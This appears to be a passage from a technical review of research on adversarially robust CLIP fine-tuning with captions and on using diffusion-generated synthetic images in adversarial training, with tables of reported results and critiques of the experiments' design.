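InternVL-2.5-8B described every ImageNet training image in about 50 words, roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder accepts. This model is a larger relative of the captioning model in the MAT experiments. Captioning took about ten days on two A100 GPUs, and training CLIP then took about ten hours on one.

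### What each attack disturbs

Waseda and colleagues attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures with each loss and measured the cosine similarity of each attacked picture to the original picture, its label text and its caption.

| Attack | Original picture | Label | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Label (TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| No text (FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
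| Caption only | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| FARE and label | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| FARE and caption (QT-AFT) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack removes more than half of the picture's similarity to the label but only about a third of its similarity to the caption. Much of what the caption describes therefore stays recognisable, and training on these pictures does little to protect it. FARE's attack moves the picture furthest from the original and lowers its similarity to both the label and the caption. QT-AFT's attack lowers the similarity to the caption most.

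The table confirms that each attack mostly disturbs its own target. It doesn't show that captions are the better target, because attacks guided by labels have the same advantage when the comparison uses labels. Evidence that captions are better has to come from tests of the trained models.

### Robustness on unseen datasets

Waseda and colleagues trained CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 1,000 pictures from each of 16 other datasets. They attacked the pictures using two of AutoAttack's loss functions, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. PMG-AFT in the table is a version of TeCoA that also keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original CLIP.

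| Method | Text | ImageNet, attacked | 16 unseen datasets, attacked | 16 unseen datasets, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Label | 32.8% | 21.8% | 43.3% |
| PMG-AFT | Label | 30.1% | 23.6% | 43.1% |
| FARE | None | 20.0% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| FARE and label | Label | 26.9% | 23.3% | 49.7% |
| QT-AFT | Caption | 19.6% | 25.8% | 51.6% |

QT-AFT had the best robust accuracy on 12 of the 16 unseen datasets, counting one tie, but the lowest of the five on ImageNet. Labels mostly protect the classes in the training set, while captions help more with classes the model hasn't trained on.

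QT-AFT beat the next-best method by 4.6 points under ten-step PGD on the full test sets, but by only 0.6 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard test.

One of the 16 datasets, PCAM, is a poor measure of robustness. The task is to detect whether a tissue image contains a tumour, and FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack. A model that gives every image the same answer would produce this pattern, since no attack could change its answers. Without PCAM, QT-AFT's lead over PMG-AFT grows from 2.2 to 2.6 points.

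PCAM also changes the ranking for a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, which Waseda and colleagues tested on 12 unseen datasets. QT-AFT averaged 24.7% accuracy under attack, below FARE's 25.5% and TeCoA's 25.0%. Without PCAM, QT-AFT led with 24.3%, compared with 23.5% for FARE and 22.9% for TeCoA.

The advantage did not carry over to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP as its image encoder. LLaVA scored 39.2 with QT-AFT's encoder and 42.1 with FARE's when captioning attacked COCO pictures.

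### Is it the text or the loss?

The last two rows of the table give the fairest comparison of captions with labels, because both methods include FARE's loss. Captions gave 2.5 points more robust accuracy on unseen datasets. But the loss also differs slightly, because the label version compares each picture with the texts of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the caption version compares it with the captions in a batch of 128.

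*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a contrastive loss helps by itself by training CLIP with one while keeping the label texts. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 14 unseen datasets, was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's 32.2%. Replacing the label texts with machine-written captions for ImageNet made the model more robust than models trained with the label-based methods. These results suggest that the wording matters more than the loss.

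Xing and colleagues got even better results, reaching 34.9%, by training on a million image–text pairs from the web, although TeCoA used slightly more pictures. Adding terms that limit how far the model's outputs and embeddings can drift raised this to 37.7%. Web captions are often carelessly written, so a caption doesn't have to be polished to be useful. The web pairs also resemble CLIP's original training data and cover a wider range of pictures than ImageNet, so their advantage may come from the images instead of the captions.

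### Length and detail

To test the effect of caption quality, Waseda and colleagues replaced the captions with ones from Mini-InternVL, which is a quarter the size of the original captioning model. Robust accuracy fell on 11 of the 16 unseen datasets, and the average across all 16 dropped from 25.8% to 24.7%.

CLIP gave the two sets of captions almost identical similarity scores, so the usual measure of alignment can't explain the difference. The captions did clearly differ in length. Mini-InternVL described one picture as "a man in a white polo shirt and cap" kneeling on grass with a fish, while the larger model also mentioned his sunglasses, camouflage trousers and grey sneakers, and a net on the ground. Waseda and colleagues conclude that mentioning more visual features improves robustness.

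The captions' accuracy may have changed along with their length. In another of their examples, Mini-InternVL called an animal on a rock a bear, while the larger model called it a marmot. At least one of the captions is wrong, and CLIP's scores did not show a general difference in quality. Shortening the larger model's captions without introducing errors would better test the effect of detail.

Model size alone doesn't determine the result. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is also much smaller than the default model, but it wrote about 50 words per picture, and its captions gave 25.5%. This fits the explanation based on detail, but it isn't strong evidence, because the gap is about one point between single training runs and changing λ alone moved the average between 24.4% and 25.8%.

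### Which words matter?

Waseda and colleagues also removed or reordered words in the long captions and trained a new model on each version. The last column is the same average without PCAM, calculated from their results.

| Captions | 16 unseen datasets, attacked | Without PCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| Nouns only | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| No function words, such as "on" or "the" | 24.9% | 24.0% |
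| No adjectives or adverbs | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| All words in random order | 24.0% | 23.0% |
| No nouns | 23.2% | 22.8% |

Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered the score by 1.5 points. Waseda and colleagues argue that these words describe properties many classes share, such as colour and shape, so learning to recognise them under attack helps with unfamiliar objects.

The nouns-only captions are hard to reconcile with this. They have no adjectives, adverbs or function words, yet they lost only 0.2 points. If adjectives were important in themselves, removing them together with nearly everything else should have done at least as much damage as removing them alone. A bare list of nouns may make the objects stand out more in the text embedding, which would offset the lost detail, or differences of a point or so may be mostly noise.

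Across 15 of the 16 datasets, removing nouns from captions did about as much harm as removing adjectives and adverbs. Nouns seem to matter most in the average over all 16 only because of PCAM, where removing them lowered robust accuracy from 44.1% to 29.1%.

Texture classification gave the opposite result. The classes in DTD, a texture dataset, are mostly adjectives such as "striped", and removing nouns from the captions raised robust accuracy there from 14.6% to 20.8%. Waseda and colleagues take this as evidence that the best caption depends on the task. This is plausible because the remaining words are closer to the texture labels. However, the DTD scores in this comparison of word types all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 96, which suggests that the test used far fewer than the 1,000 pictures they describe. If it used 96, the gain is only six more correct answers, which chance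 could easily explain.

### Screening descriptions for hallucination

A language model may hallucinate, meaning it makes up false or irrelevant statements. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (February 2026) introduces SAFT, a method that tries to remove such statements before training. The texts SAFT uses describe classes rather than individual pictures. For the class "dog", a language model might generate "a furry mammal with four legs that barks".

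SAFT was motivated by a weakness of attacks guided by a single label text. In its experiment, attacks on pictures from six animal classes always lowered their similarity to "a photo of a {label}", but only 64.8% of the attacked pictures also became less similar to richer descriptions of the same class. The attacks had partly exploited the wording of the label text instead of hiding the animal.

SAFT therefore attacks several descriptions at once:

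1. A language model writes a set of descriptions for each class.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares each description with the class name, and SAFT keeps the five most similar.
3. The attack lowers the picture's average similarity to those five, and training raises it again.

After training on TinyImageNet, SAFT reached 35.4% robust accuracy on 15 unseen datasets under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR, the best earlier method in the comparison. SAFT also beat TGA-ZSR with all 13 label texts tested, 12 of which neither method had trained on, so its robustness isn't tied to one phrase. After training on ImageNet, however, PMG-AFT was more robust than the better version of SAFT (32.8% against 31.7%), but much less accurate without an attack.

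Without the filter, SAFT's robust accuracy fell from 35.4% to 33.6%. Filtering helped on 14 of the 15 datasets and raised average clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

This is evidence for relevance more than for truth. The filter should reject "a winged mythical creature" as a description of a dog, because the text is far from the class name. It might keep "a dog has six legs", which is false but about dogs, and reject a true description that uses unusual words. It also doesn't use the training picture, so it could keep "four legs", which is true of dogs in general, for a photograph that shows only a dog's head.

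The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The number of descriptions used in the unfiltered version is not reported, and it has a large effect. On TinyImageNet and three unseen datasets, average robust accuracy was 43.9% with three descriptions, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. These differences follow no clear pattern and are several times larger than the filter's 1.7-point gain. Repeated runs of SAFT also varied, with a standard deviation of about one point.

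### Text changes that alter the meaning

Alignment can also fail when an attack changes the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* introduces LEAF, a version of FARE for CLIP's text encoder. LEAF changes a character in a caption and trains the encoder to give the altered caption the same embedding the original encoder gave the unaltered one.

LEAF searches for a harmful change by trying a space at several random positions and keeping the position with the highest loss. It then tries several random characters there and again keeps the one with the highest loss. With 50 tries at each stage, attacking 128 sentences takes about 3 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the fastest version of an earlier attack.

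Changing a single character can change what a caption means, as when "bear" becomes "beer" or "stop sign" becomes "shop sign" in the LEAF developers' examples. If LEAF trains on such changes, the encoder learns to treat different things as the same. LEAF can therefore use a constraint that accepts a change only if it leaves the sentence with fewer dictionary words. This rules out "beer" but allows a misspelling such as "!rizzly".

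The developers trained text encoders with and without this constraint and combined them with a FARE image encoder. They measured text robustness by changing one character in each article from AG-News, a dataset of news articles on four topics. They measured image accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

| Changes allowed in training | Tries per stage | Text, attacked | Images, no attack | Images, attacked |
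|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text encoder) | – | 44.5% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| Any character | 50 | 66.3% | 65.5% | 42.0% |
| No new words | 50 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 46.0% |
| Any character | 5 | 62.9% | 72.0% | 45.4% |

With 50 tries, the constraint lowered text robustness by 3.1 points but kept image accuracy 7.1 points higher without an attack and 4 points higher under attack. LEAF's final models therefore use it. Image accuracy suffers even though the image encoder is unchanged, because CLIP classifies images by comparing them with texts, and a damaged text encoder makes the class names harder to tell apart.

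The last row weakens the case for the constraint. With only five tries, unconstrained training gave almost the same text robustness and image accuracy as constrained training with 50. Two other settings, one constrained and one not, both reached 60.7% text robustness, and the unconstrained one was slightly better on images. The constraint may therefore help mainly by weakening the attack, which can also be done by using fewer tries.

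However, the text test favours unconstrained training because it also allows changes that create new words, so an encoder can get credit for robustness when it ignores a real change of meaning. A test that allowed only meaning-preserving changes would compare the two training methods more fairly.

### Which properties have separate tests?

Most of these experiments changed more than one property of the text at once:

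| Property | What else changed |
|---|---|
| Captions instead of labels | The set of texts that the loss compares |
| Length and detail | The captioning model, and possibly its error rate |
| Adjectives and adverbs | Length and grammar |
| Word order | Accuracy and naturalness |
| Relevance to the class | Possibly the number of descriptions |
| Preserved meaning in altered text | The strength of the attack |
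| Web captions instead of labels | The pictures |

Shuffling the word order comes closest to testing one factor separately, since the shuffled captions contain the same words. But shuffling can attach "white" to the fish instead of the shirt, which harms alignment, and it produces text unlike what a person would write, which widens the distribution gap. Either could explain the 1.8-point loss.

None of these experiments changed factual accuracy alone. A test could do this by replacing some correct details in QT-AFT's captions with wrong ones of the same kind, such as a red collar with a blue one, which would leave length, grammar and style almost unchanged. Until someone runs such a test, there is better evidence that detailed captions help than that false ones hurt.

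## Can generation and selection improve all three properties at once?

Generation and selection can, in principle, improve all three properties at once. The generator in the earlier worked example did so by redrawing only the details that the caption leaves open. In practice, settings that improve one property usually worsen another. In most tests, methods that steer or filter generated images have raised robust accuracy by less than a percentage point over ordinary images from the same generator.

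### Guidance weight

At each step, a diffusion model estimates the noise in the picture and removes some of it. Most text-to-image models also use classifier-free guidance. They estimate the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here x_t is the noisy picture at step t, c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance weight. When w = 0, the prompt has no effect, and when w = 1, the result is the ordinary estimate for that prompt.

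Apart from its scale, the noise estimate gives the direction in which pictures become less probable. By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is then the direction in which the prompt fits the picture less well. Removing more of it pushes the picture towards a better fit. The finished pictures roughly follow the distribution

$$p_w(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^w$$

This is only approximate, because the model applies guidance to noisy pictures, not finished ones.

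To see the effect on all three properties, suppose a single number x describes each picture and has a standard normal distribution over all pictures. Suppose also that the prompt c fits best at x = 2, with p(c | x) proportional to exp(−(x − 2)²/2). Among the guided pictures, x then has mean 2w/(1 + w) and variance 1/(1 + w).

| Guidance weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Average squared distance from the best fit | Squared Fréchet gap to real pictures for this prompt |
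|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 7.5 | 1.76 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

Raising the guidance weight above 1 makes images match the prompt better, but it also makes them less varied and moves them away from the real distribution. A perfect generator would need no extra guidance, but real generators make some poor images, and a moderately higher weight removes many of them.

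*GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work on synthetic training data typically used a guidance weight of 2. Waseda and colleagues made their text-to-image variants with the Hugging Face library's default settings, which give Stable Diffusion a weight of 7.5. The higher weight may partly explain why those variants looked synthetic and had a large distribution gap. Repeating the experiment with a weight of 2 would test this.

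There is little direct evidence about guidance weight in adversarial training, partly because much of the CIFAR-10 research uses an unconditional DDPM, which takes no prompt and so has no guidance weight to vary. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) covers a related method, which steers a diffusion model with a separate classifier. An adversarially trained classifier gave a better FID on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary one at every guidance scale tested, reaching 7.58 at a scale of 0.125. But FID measures image quality, not the robustness of a model trained on the images.

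### Image-to-image strength

The image-to-image method adds noise to a real picture and then lets the diffusion model remove it, guided by the caption. The noisy starting point is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

where x₀ is the original and ε is random noise. Stable Diffusion does this to a compressed version of the picture. The strength setting determines how far through the noising process the method starts, and ᾱ is the share of the variance that still comes from the original. Stable Diffusion's noise schedule gives these values:

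| Strength | Share of variance from the original |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.5% |

Noise hides fine detail before overall layout. At a strength of 0.5, the model therefore redraws textures and small objects but tends to keep the arrangement of the scene. At 1, almost nothing of the original remains, and the method is nearly the same as text-to-image generation.

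Waseda and colleagues chose an image-to-image strength of 0.5 to limit the distribution shift. They give no scores for other strengths, but their main results allow a rough comparison. Average robust recall was 28.0% without variants (equivalent to a strength of 0), 30.6% with image-to-image variants at 0.5, and 28.0% with text-to-image variants (equivalent to a strength of about 1). A peak at an intermediate strength fits the expected trade-off, but the best value could still be 0.3 or 0.7. The comparison is inexact because the number of variants per original also differed.

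### Prompt detail

Detailed prompts can restore some of the variety that guidance removes. For any measured feature x of the pictures in a class, the total variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid c]\big)$$

The first part is the variation among pictures made from the same prompt, which guidance reduces. The second is the variation between prompts. If every prompt is "a photo of a cat", the second part is zero. Prompts that put the cat on a sofa, a blanket or a cushion increase it, even if each prompt produces nearly the same picture every time.

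More detailed prompts don't guarantee a better match to real data, though. The prompts need to describe each kind of scene about as often as it occurs in real photographs, and the generator has to follow them. Captions of real photographs meet the first requirement well, but getting them requires the photographs that synthetic data might be meant to replace.

### Why newer text-to-image models can be worse

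Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 as sources of training data. They used each model to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with a guidance weight of 2. They then trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each model's images, without adversarial training, and tested it on real photographs. This table shows some of their results for prompts containing only the class name.

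| Source of training images | Release year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
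| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newer models generally make better-looking pictures and follow prompts more closely, but classifiers trained on their pictures tend to do worse on real photographs. The decline isn't steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both models from 2023. Release date isn't the only factor, since the only models below 17% were Qwen-Image and three fast versions designed to make a picture in a few steps.

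Adamkiewicz and colleagues explain the decline using density and coverage, the nearest-neighbour measures described earlier. Many of the models that produced poor classifiers had high density and low coverage. Their pictures cluster in a small part of the real distribution and often show the main object in the centre against a plain or blurred background. Such pictures are easy to classify, which explains the high accuracy on new images from the same source. A few models, including Stable Diffusion XL, had both low density and low coverage, so their pictures had also shifted away from real ones.

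To test more detailed prompts, Adamkiewicz and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences. Classifiers trained on pictures generated from these captions did better on real photographs than with class names alone. The paper's detailed results show that coverage rose and density fell, especially for image generators that had done badly with class names, but its introduction describes the opposite. Reducing the variety of captions, from 500 per class to 100 with five pictures each, hurt results more for the newer generators that benefited most from captions.

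Better captions hardly improved fine texture, partly because most of these generators work on compressed images and then decode the result, which loses detail. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on real photographs compressed and decoded with Stable Diffusion 1.5's components, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%, and from 51.6% to 37.6% for classifiers that used only fine detail. Changing the prompt or guidance weight can't restore detail that the decoder can't reproduce.

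We can only infer how these results apply to robust accuracy, because none of the classifiers were adversarially trained. Bayat and Rish (2024) found in *Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data* that synthetic data significantly helped adversarial training but did not help ordinary training. They also suggest that adversarial training steers models away from features that are easy to learn but easy to disturb. If so, poor fine texture might do less harm in adversarial training. Low coverage would probably still matter, because a classifier can't learn from kinds of images that are missing from its training data.

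### Selecting the most realistic images

Sehwag and colleagues tried to reduce the distribution gap by filtering DDPM images. They used a discriminator trained to withstand small perturbations, the same approach as in ARC, and gave each image a synthetic score:

$$s(x) = \min_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sigma(x')$$

Here σ(x′) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x′ is synthetic, and ε is 0.25/255. A low score means a tiny change can make the image pass as real.

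In one experiment, six million synthetic images were sorted by score into ten equal groups, and a ResNet-18 was adversarially trained on each group together with the real training images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by up to 4 points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring groups.

The filter made less difference in their main experiments, where they kept the ten million lowest-scoring images out of 15 million and compared them with ten million random ones:

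| Attack limit | Network | Random images | Selected images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 55.6% | 55.7% | 0.1 points |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | WRN-34-10 | 60.3% | 60.6% | 0.3 points |
| ℓ2, 127/255 | ResNet-18 | 74.0% | 74.4% | 0.4 points |
| ℓ2, 127/255 | WRN-34-10 | 77.1% | 77.8% | 0.7 points |

The smaller gain makes sense because the filter kept two-thirds of the images, so most of them could also appear in a random sample. Filtering also adds generation time. Sehwag and colleagues needed about 24 hours to generate a million images on a small GPU cluster, so five million discarded images would add about five days.

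This kind of selection can sacrifice diversity. Suppose half of all real photographs are outdoor scenes, but only 40% of generated images are, and the generated images are otherwise realistic. An ideal discriminator would then rate every outdoor image as more likely to be real than every indoor one, because outdoor scenes are more common among real photographs than generated ones. Keeping the top two-thirds of 300 generated images would leave all 120 outdoor scenes and only 80 indoor ones. Outdoor scenes would go from 40% of the images to 60%, which is just as far from the real share of 50%.

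Random selection with the right probabilities would avoid this. Keeping every outdoor image and a random two-thirds of the indoor ones would leave 120 of each. In general, a filter can correct the distribution by keeping each image with a probability proportional to p(x)/p̂(x), where p is the real distribution and p̂ is the generated one. But the filter needs an accurate estimate of this ratio, and it can't add kinds of images that the generator never makes.

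Sehwag and colleagues also tested a filter for label accuracy, which is the classifier equivalent of alignment. They discarded an image if two classifiers disagreed about its class and neither was at least 90% confident. The filter raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. It may also remove unusual but correctly labelled images, since those are harder to classify.

### Contrastive-DP: making classes easier to distinguish

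Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, argue that synthetic images should make the classes easy to tell apart. They start from the Gaussian model described earlier, with real class means μ and −μ. The synthetic classes have the same noise, but their means are cμ and −cμ. Under the conditions of their theorem, the expected robust error is at most 0.1% if the number of synthetic examples ñ satisfies

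$$\tilde{n} \;\ge\; \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where n is the number of labelled real examples, d is the number of dimensions and ε is the perturbation limit. Doubling the distance between the classes therefore halves this sufficient number of synthetic examples.

In a simulation with 100 dimensions, ten synthetic examples gave 65.6% robust accuracy at c = 1 and 76.0% at c = 1.5, while ten real examples gave 68.4%. With 100 examples, the synthetic data at c = 1.5 beat real data by only about one point. They beat real data because of a deliberate distribution gap. Their class means are farther apart with no added noise, so each example is more informative about the direction that separates the means.

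Photographs have no single known direction like this, so Ouyang and colleagues use a contrastive loss instead. Their method, Contrastive-DP, generates images in batches and changes the noise estimate at each step:

$$\Delta x_t = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell_{\text{contrast}}$$

Here ε_θ is the usual noise estimate, ℓ_contrast is the contrastive loss and λ controls its influence. The loss pushes apart the embeddings of different images in the batch. One version does this for all images, including those of the same class. Another focuses on similar images that probably belong to different classes.

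The experiments compare Contrastive-DP with unsteered DDPM and with DDIM, a faster way to generate images with the same model. All the networks are WRN-28-10s, tested with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the results are averages of three runs.

| Synthetic images | DDIM | DDIM with Contrastive-DP | DDPM | DDPM with Contrastive-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | 58.28% | 58.62% |
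| 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | 59.03% | 59.74% |

With the TRADES loss, Contrastive-DP did better in five of the six comparisons, with an average gain of 0.3 points across all six. The standard deviations range from 0.06 to 0.28 points, so some of the individual differences could be due to chance. On a dataset of traffic signs, also with TRADES, the gain was about 0.3 points, from 56.01% to 56.27%. Ordinary DDPM images had already raised robust accuracy there by 10 points. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Contrastive-DP again did better in five of six comparisons. The gain was 1.65 points with a million DDPM images and at most 0.69 points in the other comparisons.

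Some of the gain may come from filtering rather than steering. A separate test included a version that kept only the images a classifier was most certain about. Its clean accuracy is identical to that of the DDIM version of Contrastive-DP at all three dataset sizes, so the main results probably include this filter. It is unclear whether the unsteered images were filtered the same way.

Contrastive-DP gives up some closeness to the real distribution to separate the classes. It can also reduce diversity within a class. In a two-dimensional simulation, the version that separates classes produced much less varied examples than an unsteered diffusion model did. Real photographs include animals and vehicles that are hard to identify, and a classifier trained mainly on clear examples may not learn to handle them.

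### Favouring difficult images

Li and colleagues' method, GenDataAgent, takes the opposite approach and generates images similar to the ones a classifier finds hardest:

1. Adapt Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the target dataset, and train a classifier on the real images.
2. Find the real images for which the classifier gives the correct class the lowest probability.
3. Have Llama-2 slightly change the scene in each image's caption, then generate pictures from the new captions.
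4. Remove likely outliers, train on the remaining pictures together with the real ones, and repeat from step 2.

To find outliers, Li and colleagues calculate how strongly each pixel affects the score for the image's class at three points during training. These effects usually start large and shrink as the classifier learns from similar images. If they hardly change, the image probably doesn't belong to the real distribution, so the method discards the images with the least change in each class.

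GenDataAgent directly tries to improve all three properties, with a separate component for each. It uses a guidance weight of 7.5 for image quality and relies on the changed captions for variety. For example, it turns a caption that places an Abyssinian cat on a couch into versions with the cat on a velvet cushion or a vintage armchair. The averages below come from Li and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on six image datasets.

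| Training data | Intended benefit of the new component | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | – | 85.2% |
| With ordinary synthetic images | More data | 85.9% |
| With a focus on difficult images | Complementarity | 86.4% |
| With changed captions | Diversity | 86.7% |
| With outliers removed | Smaller distribution gap | 87.0% |

The full method raised accuracy by 1.1 points over ordinary synthetic images. Each component helped on average, which is the best evidence here that different methods can be combined to improve several properties. But the accuracy scores don't show whether each component changed its intended property, and these experiments used ordinary rather than adversarial training.

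Focusing on difficult images also makes hard cases more common than they are in reality, so the synthetic data matches the real distribution less closely. This focus could be a bigger problem in adversarial training, because an attack can more easily change what an ambiguous picture shows, as with the horse that came to look like a dog. The model would then learn the wrong label.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a limited test of difficulty under adversarial training. They selected Contrastive-DP images either by how certain a classifier was about the image's class or by the size of the loss gradient, which is large when training on an image would change the classifier a lot. The robust accuracies below come from a stricter evaluation than their main results do.

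| Images selected | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient of the ordinary loss | 49.47% | 55.17% | 57.11% |
| Largest gradient of the adversarial loss | 55.23% | 55.42% | 57.18% |
| Most certain classification | 53.91% | 55.79% | 56.84% |

Choosing images that were difficult under attack worked best with 50,000 and a million images, but choosing easy ones worked best with 200,000. With 50,000 images, selection by difficulty under ordinary training gave 5.8 points less than selection by difficulty under attack. The comparison has no random sample of Contrastive-DP images, so it doesn't measure how much any of the three methods gained over random selection.

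### Can a smaller set replace a larger one?

Better images could be useful even without raising final accuracy if fewer of them were needed. In Ouyang and colleagues' DDIM experiments, increasing the synthetic set from 50,000 to 200,000 images raised robust accuracy by 1.54 points, or about 0.77 points per doubling. At that rate, matching the 0.31 points gained from Contrastive-DP at 50,000 images would take about 30% more ordinary images. That difference is modest, and calculating the contrastive loss at every generation step offsets part of the computation saved by generating fewer images.

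The reduction in synthetic images can be larger in ordinary training. With one synthetic image for every ten real ones, GenDataAgent matched or beat an earlier method that used as many synthetic images as real ones. On some datasets with very similar classes, giving the earlier method ten times more synthetic images lowered its accuracy. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, robust accuracy has kept improving with millions of diffusion-generated images. A selection method that greatly reduces the number of synthetic images needed in ordinary training may therefore reduce it far less in adversarial training.
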